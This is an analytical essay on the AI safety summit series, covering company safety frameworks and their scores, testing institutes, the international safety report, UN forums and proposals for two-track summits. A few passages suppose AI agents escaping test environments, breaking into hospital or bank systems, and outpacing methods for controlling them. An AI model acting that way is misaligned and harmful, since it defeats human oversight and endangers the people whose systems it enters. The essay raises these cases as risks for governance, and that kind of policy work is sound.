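Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

These industries have had decades of practice, so low scores are not surprising. It may be fairer to compare AI companies with what their competitors already promise. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

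Stelling and colleagues found that companies were especially vague about how much risk they would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In the Seoul text, the companies had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a company never defines "severe", neither a government nor the company's own staff can show that it has broken its promise.

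The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a firm may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. All the authors did the work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management. One of them, Siméon Campos, also criticised the Paris programme.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a more recent judgement, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks.

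| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Five of the seven companies that signed had published a framework, and neither of the two that never signed had. This suggests that signing helped, but companies that already meant to publish a framework were probably also more willing to sign. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but didn't publish, got the same grades as the two companies that never signed, so signing alone made no visible difference.

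The reviewers' most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, which weakens the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. In the pathogen example, such a company might release the chatbot because a rival already sold one just as dangerous.

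The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approaches if they explained the changes in public. Some revision is sensible, and an updated policy may be stricter than the one it replaces. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to reconcile with the promise to explain changes.

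Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That might justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral had promised to publish one.

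### From a promise to a law

Since Seoul, the frameworks have gained some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

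Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with providing a platform for the EU code. That influence may be the most important result of the early agenda, because a company cannot drop a legal duty as easily as a promise. It is plausible, but lawmakers could also have taken the idea of frameworks directly from companies that had them before Seoul. The laws now seem to be driving some of the improvement in companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

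A few companies also used their frameworks to address broad issues. Cohere's covers illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Neither framework would force a bank to correct its own scoring program, but both show that a promise about frontier AI can also cover bias.

### The institutes and their network

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for research on AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) suggests ways to cooperate, such as sharing information about models or creating tests together, but it sets no budget or deadline and does not require anyone to take part.

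Governments launched the network that November. Kenya joined although it had not signed, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, are not members. Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026, two years after Seoul. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the issue gained wider attention in Germany during a debate over whether Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, might be used in cyber attacks on the financial system. So the summits only partly explain the spread of institutes.

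The British and American institutes, the two oldest, soon changed their names and priorities. Britain narrowed its institute's remit while the summits were taking on more topics. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported.

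The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) reported that the center stayed inside the federal standards agency as the industry's main government contact for testing.

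The network also dropped "safety" from its name. Since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has kept working under the new name, and its members had just finished their first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that guidance.

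The guidance covers how independent testers can choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities, and make results comparable. If one laboratory gives a model a single attempt at a hacking task and another gives it 50, they may reach opposite conclusions about the model. Shared methods help prevent this, though the network took about 20 months to produce its first guidance. It plans to cover agents next.

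The institutes' main weakness is that they depend on companies' goodwill. Wählisch notes that the British institute may not be able to make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. The institute also needs access to companies' models, so if it criticises a company too harshly, it might lose that company's cooperation. Companies can mention a government test in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

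Government access to AI models has improved since the slow start after Bletchley. According to Brookings, the American centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Brookings says it is unclear how this will fit with the centre's tests. Governments had discussed such access at Bletchley, but this progress came much later and through national agreements.

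### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific review, at first called the "State of the Science" report. An interim edition came out for the Seoul summit, where states resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi.

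The report has been the most durable result of Bletchley. Work on it continued even though three successive hosts had quite different priorities, and it did not depend on each host giving the report a prominent place in the programme. At Paris, for example, people discussed it away from the main stage.

It is harder to show that the report has changed policy. The leaders at Seoul intended to use assessments like it to guide their policies, but only "where appropriate". Two weeks after the Paris summit, a British minister cited the report's warning that risks may come from models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In the same statement, the minister called the AI Security Institute critical to dealing with these risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute already existed, so the minister was using the report to support an existing policy.

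Participants in a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 thought international forums were converging on a similar set of risks, partly because of this report and the first report from a UN scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so some agreement between the two reports is unsurprising. A shared description of the risks is useful, but governments can agree on it without doing anything about the risks.

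### What came of the broader agendas?

According to CSIS, the signatories of the Paris statement agreed to step up their work on AI's environmental impact "without substantial commitments". Around the summit, France and its partners also launched a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition on sustainability.

Launching the foundation and the coalition shows that people are willing to start something. To produce results, the foundation would have to pay for tools that people use, and the coalition would have to change how companies build or run data centres. Without evidence of this, neither can fairly be called a success or a failure. It is also too early to judge the New Delhi promises on usage statistics and languages, which are less than ten months old.

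The narrow agenda also had failures. In Seoul, ministers planned proposals on risk thresholds, which had a narrow subject and a deadline, but the Paris statement did not include them. Many companies met the same deadline for their frameworks. One difference is that each company had to produce its own framework, so it was clear which company was responsible if one was missing, while no single government was responsible for the thresholds.

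A promise about a broad issue could be just as specific. For instance, the makers of hiring software could promise to publish, by the next summit, how often their programs reject women and men with similar qualifications. Outsiders could then check which companies had done so, as METR did with the safety frameworks. No summit has yet produced such a promise about hiring software, so there is no evidence of whether companies would keep it.

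The results of a broad agenda are also harder to find because fewer people track them in the way that METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute track promises about frontier risks. If a project for public interest AI gave a rural clinic better software, the benefit might appear only in a local health study that doesn't mention the summit. The narrow agenda may therefore look somewhat more successful than it was.

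But people have gained little legal protection in the meantime from harms caused by AI systems already in use. Britain had relied on work outside the summits to deal with such harms, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring, by 16 months, Brookings reported. Nothing suggests that the summits caused the delay.

### Was the narrow scope the cause?

The early summits probably produced firmer results, but there are only four cases, and several things changed at once. Paris had a broader agenda than Bletchley, but it was also larger, led by France instead of Britain, and third in the series instead of first. It opened three weeks after President Trump returned to office, while Bletchley took place under President Biden. No host has tried a large summit on frontier risks alone or a small one on broad issues alone, so nobody can separate the effects of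 scope and size.

Novelty may explain much of what the first summit achieved. Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that international forums commonly become less productive over time. If participants lose faith in a forum, they send less senior people and put less effort into negotiations, which discourages everyone else. The first summit also had easier gains available, since Britain could found a testing institute while later hosts had to improve something that already existed.

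Some of the early results were also under way before the meetings. Anthropic's policy predated Bletchley, and several companies made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 without a summit. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well companies kept those promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, while the average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. These scores use a different scale from those for the safety frameworks, so we can't say which promises companies kept better. But the White House promises show that a government can get specific promises from a small group of companies without a summit, though compliance is uneven there too.

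The change of American administration complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that a narrower focus should make it easier to win American support. The United States refused the Paris statement but endorsed the even vaguer New Delhi declaration, and its reported objection to mentioning existential risk would also be an obstacle to a narrow text. But the United States is still in the network of institutes and has expanded its testing agreements, which suggests that it prefers narrow technical work, though not necessarily a summit declaration about it.

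The New Delhi endorsements are also weak evidence for a broad agenda, because the governments promised so little. Most of the early texts were equally non-binding, so a narrow agenda was not enough to get governments to accept obligations.

### The Montreal Protocol comparison

Velasco and colleagues support their case for a clear scope with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They attribute its success partly to a clearly defined scope. The example is reasonable because negotiators could list the chemicals, set dates for reducing them, and measure how much each country produced.

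The comparison is weaker for AI summits. The protocol is a treaty, so its limits bind the countries that join, whereas a government can ignore a summit declaration. Its subject is also much more stable, because the listed chemicals stay the same while frontier models change within months. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes for most uses of the banned chemicals, whereas an AI model's ability to find flaws in software may also make it useful to an attacker.

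The protocol succeeded with a narrow subject and very wide participation, so it also doesn't support keeping the guest list small. Every member of the UN has joined it, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. Its membership is closer to the New Delhi guest list than to the one at Bletchley.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that people kept working on several promises from Bletchley and Seoul, and that outsiders could check the results. The evidence that those summits caused the work is moderate for the scientific report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, and for the frameworks companies published around the Paris deadline. It is weaker for the institutes and the laws on safety frameworks, because national governments had their own reasons to act.

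The case for narrow promises is therefore stronger than the case for narrow summits. A host has good reason to ask named companies or governments for a specific document by a specific date, whether the subject is biological weapons or hiring software. There is little evidence that it also needs to drop other subjects from the programme, and almost none that it needs to invite fewer countries.

It is also unclear how much safer any of this has made people. Companies wrote frameworks but later weakened some of their most important pledges. Institutes learned to test models but had no power to stop them.

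## Can one summit serve both purposes?

A host could try to cover both frontier risks and broad issues at one summit if it can get firm promises without dropping other subjects. Governments could also send the broad issues to another forum, stop holding summits, or make access to AI's benefits depend on safety. Under any of these arrangements, they would have to settle who takes part, who speaks for the people AI affects, and how to keep one half of the work from leaving the other with little substance.

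### The two-track proposal

The most detailed plan for covering both frontier risks and wider social issues is the two-track summit in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. They wanted the series to stay focused on "advanced AI", roughly the same as frontier AI, and considered three possible scopes.

A summit only on the safety of advanced AI, like Bletchley, would concentrate effort but might seem preoccupied with dangers. A summit that added the benefits of advanced AI, such as faster scientific research, would attract more participants and still have a clear subject. A summit that also covered general problems, such as misinformation of every kind, would be the most inclusive, but Velasco and colleagues feared that it would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summit series into older disputes, such as how to govern social media.

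Their proposal would split governance and benefits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. A core group of countries would qualify by agreed criteria, which could include AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. Leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if governments wanted to reserve membership for states. Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest, with a wider membership and an agenda set by the host.

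The suggested core group consists of the governments that backed the testing agreement at Bletchley (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU), plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

Velasco and colleagues also recommend that governments focus any political declaration on Track 1, to keep up momentum on governing advanced AI. Track 2 could produce other results, such as joint projects. The New Delhi declaration a year later gives this advice some support, because about 90 governments and international organisations endorsed a text that named no danger from AI.

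### Two days in two rooms

The table shows how a host might run a two-day summit this way. The topics are invented, and the joint session at the end is not part of the proposal.

| Time | Track 1: core group, with companies observing | Track 2: about 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Day one, morning | Which promises from the last summit have governments and companies kept? | AI in schools and clinics |
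| Day one, afternoon | How should countries warn one another when an AI agent enters outside systems? | Sharing data and computing power |
| Day two, morning | Leaders settle a declaration | Partners announce joint projects |
| Day two, afternoon | Joint session: the core group reports to everyone | Joint session |

On the first afternoon, the companies could explain how they detect an AI agent that has left its test environment, but governments would make the decisions. Kenya's minister would be in the other room, because Kenya was the only member of the international network of testing institutes missing from the suggested core group. If an American company's agent later broke into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, Kenya would depend on a warning system it had not helped design.

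A union that wanted to discuss biased hiring software would struggle to fit the topic into either track. Track 1 is about advanced AI, and Velasco and colleagues mostly describe Track 2 as covering the opportunities that advanced AI presents. They also mention its "broader implications for society", so a sympathetic host could include the topic there. But an old program that ranks job applicants is not advanced AI, and the union would be raising a harm in a track designed for benefits.

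Velasco and colleagues also want the core group to hold a technical meeting between the annual summits, to review scientific progress and earlier promises. This should make Track 1 more productive, but its members would meet twice as often as everyone else. The memo lists a "two-tiered system" among the possible drawbacks.

### What could go wrong with two tracks

Thirteen countries that took part at Bletchley are not in the suggested core group: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. They could all endorse the 2023 declaration on frontier AI, but under the proposal they would probably have no part in negotiating the next one.

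Velasco and colleagues expect complaints about "a small club of rich countries". Published criteria would help a little, because an excluded government could see what it lacked. But a country can't easily acquire a leading AI developer. A better remedy might be the mixed membership that the memo also considers, with a permanent core and guests chosen by the host. A host could then invite countries where AI agents had already attacked hospitals or banks.

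Inviting guests would not settle who speaks for people affected by AI. The plan gives companies a place in Track 1 but does not reserve one for unions, patients or campaigners. Hung, who also favours combining broad and specialised discussions, would include a balanced mix of governments, companies, researchers and civil society in each specialised group, which would then report its findings to the larger meeting. Hung concedes that many parallel panels could overstretch attention and organisers' resources, but a two-track summit would need far fewer panels.

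Track 2 might also achieve little, because without a declaration to negotiate, ministers could spend two days visiting stands and announcing projects while the core group did the diplomatic work. Track 1 is also vulnerable, because each host would keep the final say over its summit's results.

A few rules would offer some protection. The host could run the tracks on different days so that small delegations could attend both. It could also publish the two agendas together and ask participants in each track to make at least one promise that outsiders could check. In Track 2, for example, governments could promise to publish the error rates of the software they use to assess benefit claims.

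Velasco and colleagues accept that a separate track for advanced AI could create "artificial divisions", but think its unique challenges justify one. They also want countries to regulate it consistently. Their case for a separate track is convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but less convincing for a popular chatbot that flatters vulnerable users. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel has documented links between such flattery and severe mental health harms. The chatbot may run on an advanced model, but doctors and families, who know most about the harm, would more likely be in Track 2.

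The hardest problem may be disagreement between the United States and China, the two largest members of the core group. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A group without them could do little about frontier AI, but each is building a group of its own. The American-led Pax Silica, which is mainly about supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

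Several participants in the Brookings discussion in July feared that these groups would deepen the division. They saw more promise in cooperation on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving openly released models. A core group would probably have to start with such matters too. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested another narrow subject, an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He thought all countries could support it. If he is right, there is little reason to negotiate such an agreement among only 16 members.

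### Could other forums take the broad issues?

Governments could keep a summit small and discuss the broad issues elsewhere, instead of dividing it in two. Britain tried this in 2023, but many of its guests did not belong to most of the forums it relied on for those issues. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, recommended that the UN concentrate on access to AI and on helping countries build their capacity, and leave other parts of AI governance to more flexible networks. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* also favours separate, parallel efforts, with safety institutes offering guidance on risks.

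The UN now has a forum that could take on the broad issues. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part.

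The Dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects; the gaps between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. According to the United Nations, the safety theme also covered how to make different approaches to governance compatible. The programme was broad, but delegates still had to choose between the session on opportunities and the one on gaps between countries, which ran at the same time, according to the schedule in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

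The scientific panel, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. The report found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents were developing more slowly. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the report also covers bias, sexual deepfakes and the environmental cost of AI infrastructure. The panel therefore studies both frontier risks and wider social issues, the two sides of the dispute over summit agendas. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

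### Did the UN leave a gap?

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs saw governments and other participants converging: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need to cooperate. The list does not include testing frontier models or keeping control of them.

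According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), governments often called for coordination in their national statements but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, made the related criticism in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) that the UN deals with AI's effects on society but has no meaningful presence where companies build, test and release frontier models.

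Accascina wants the UN to start with a small evaluation unit. AI companies would give it the kind of voluntary access they already give the British and American institutes, so other countries could benefit from the results. That would be useful, but a unit with no legal powers would depend on the companies' goodwill, as those institutes do.

The UN Security Council did discuss frontier risks in September, at a high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio warned the meeting about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power, and called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. The Council can make binding decisions, but it would have some of the same problems as a small summit because it has only 15 members, and the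 United States and China can each veto a resolution.

The Dialogue also left gaps on the broad issues. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, found that participants seldom identified who was responsible for harms, whether frontier companies or governments that use AI badly. Military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, although the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Sending the broad issues to the UN would therefore secure time to discuss access and skills, but perhaps not harms such as a welfare program wrongly refusing someone benefits.

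Such a person would at least have more potential advocates. More than half the written suggestions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Five coalitions of campaigners also agreed on a joint account of the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). But Aneja and Gupta argue that officials still set the terms, and they want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to influence the Dialogue's findings.

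Getting to the meetings is also a problem. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that holding them in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers. Rebecca Finlay, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, led the Dialogue's safety theme with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Their joint article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), called for a fund to help poorer governments, researchers and campaigners attend, like the one for the UN's climate science panel.

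### Keeping separate forums connected

With separate forums, a session on data centres can't take time from one on biological weapons. But people in one forum may ignore the work of the other. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out that the New Delhi declaration did not mention the UN panel or the coming Dialogue. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora saw a similar problem inside the UN, where scientists and diplomats had no structured way to work together. They want a formal channel for the panel's evidence and a common safety baseline that draws on existing texts, including the frontier AI commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The baseline would bring those commitments into a forum open to all countries.

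The Geneva meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing forums and let smaller coalitions move ahead on shared problems. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as common terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible incident reports. Chatham House thinks this could not constrain the United States or China but could help other countries' rules work together.

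Governments could split the topics between two meetings in 2027, discussing access, rights and development at the second Dialogue in May and frontier risks at the Geneva summit in June. The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, seven weeks before the summit, and one of its co-chairs is the UN ambassador of South Korea, which hosted an earlier summit. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, saw early signs that Switzerland would return to safety and security, but the Swiss have since chosen a broader theme.

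Governments could use an existing group for the small meeting instead. In June 2026, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the summit's discussions of AI covered incident sharing. India, Kenya and Brazil were among the partner countries. But China is not a G7 member, which is a serious drawback for a forum on frontier risks. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so it would be a better place for them to talk, though most developing countries have no seat of their own there.

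### Should governments end the summits?

According to CSIS, the European officials who considered asking for an end to the summits after Paris had alternatives in mind. They named the Global Partnership on AI, the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation), and the compact's scientific panel, which was only planned at the time.

Ending the series would do less harm now than it would have then. The panel has reported, the testing institutes have their own network, and the EU and California have rules on frontier developers. Summits are also no longer the only regular occasion for national leaders to meet company chiefs. In July 2026, a UN agency launched a commission of about 44 members that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

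But the UN forums may not last either. The panel has a three-year term, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Oweke expects governments to review both between October 2027 and August 2028, when they could strengthen or close them. It would be safer to keep the summits until that review, because if governments gave them up earlier and then closed the UN forums, they might have no broad forum on AI.

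It is also unclear who could end the series. No treaty created it, so governments have nothing formal to dissolve. If European governments stayed away, the United Arab Emirates could still hold its summit in 2028 with whoever came. Those governments would have less influence over the agenda, and campaigners would lose a chance to question the companies and leaders who attended.

Ending the summits might change little for people harmed by AI systems already in use, because the summits have done little for them. The bigger loss would be in work on frontier risks, which the UN Dialogue has not yet taken over. The Seoul summit, for example, gave companies a fixed date for publishing their safety frameworks. A network of technical experts could not easily put the same pressure on a chief executive.

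### Exchanging access for safety

Before the Paris summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested linking the two agendas. Countries could promise to follow good safety practice in exchange for projects that bring them AI's benefits. For instance, a group of countries might offer Kenya cheap computing power and access to a leading model for its clinics. In return, Kenya would agree to test medical systems before doctors relied on them and to report serious failures.

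Both sides would have to attend, because neither could agree alone to exchange access to AI for promises on safety. Many governments would have a reason to come. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI as the only recurring theme of the UN Dialogue that could produce commitments. Linking the agendas would also make it harder for a host to drop either one, because the offer of access and the promises on safety would depend on each other.

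One objection is that these promises would come from the wrong countries. Kenya does not build frontier models, so it can do little to stop one escaping from a test. A fairer bargain would also bind the developers. A company might promise to test its model in Swahili and to warn the Kenyan authorities promptly if one of its agents entered Kenyan systems.

Access and security are already linked, but the US government alone sets the terms. PassBlue reported that the US Commerce Department had allowed about 100 American institutions to use Anthropic's most capable model, two weeks after export controls had taken it offline for everyone. According to Brookings, many members of Pax Silica now want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. At a summit, they could at least negotiate the conditions of access together.

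But those who offer access have limited bargaining power, because a country that dislikes the conditions can use openly released Chinese models instead. Brookings found that several firms were already turning to these models where American models were harder to get or afford. Countries would be more willing to accept conditions that helped them directly, such as shared incident reports or tests in local languages.

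A bargain between governments also might not protect their citizens. A government could follow every agreed practice for frontier models while using older software to watch its critics or cut off their benefits. To protect them, the conditions would have to cover systems already in use, for example by giving anyone refused a benefit the right to have a person review the decision.

A host could combine this idea with the two-track summit. Delegates could work out the safety practices in Track 1 and the offers of access in Track 2, with neither taking effect until both were ready. This risks deadlock, because a dispute over who pays for computing power could hold up an urgent agreement on biological weapons. It would make sense to link only the long-term projects and let governments agree separately on anything that could not wait.
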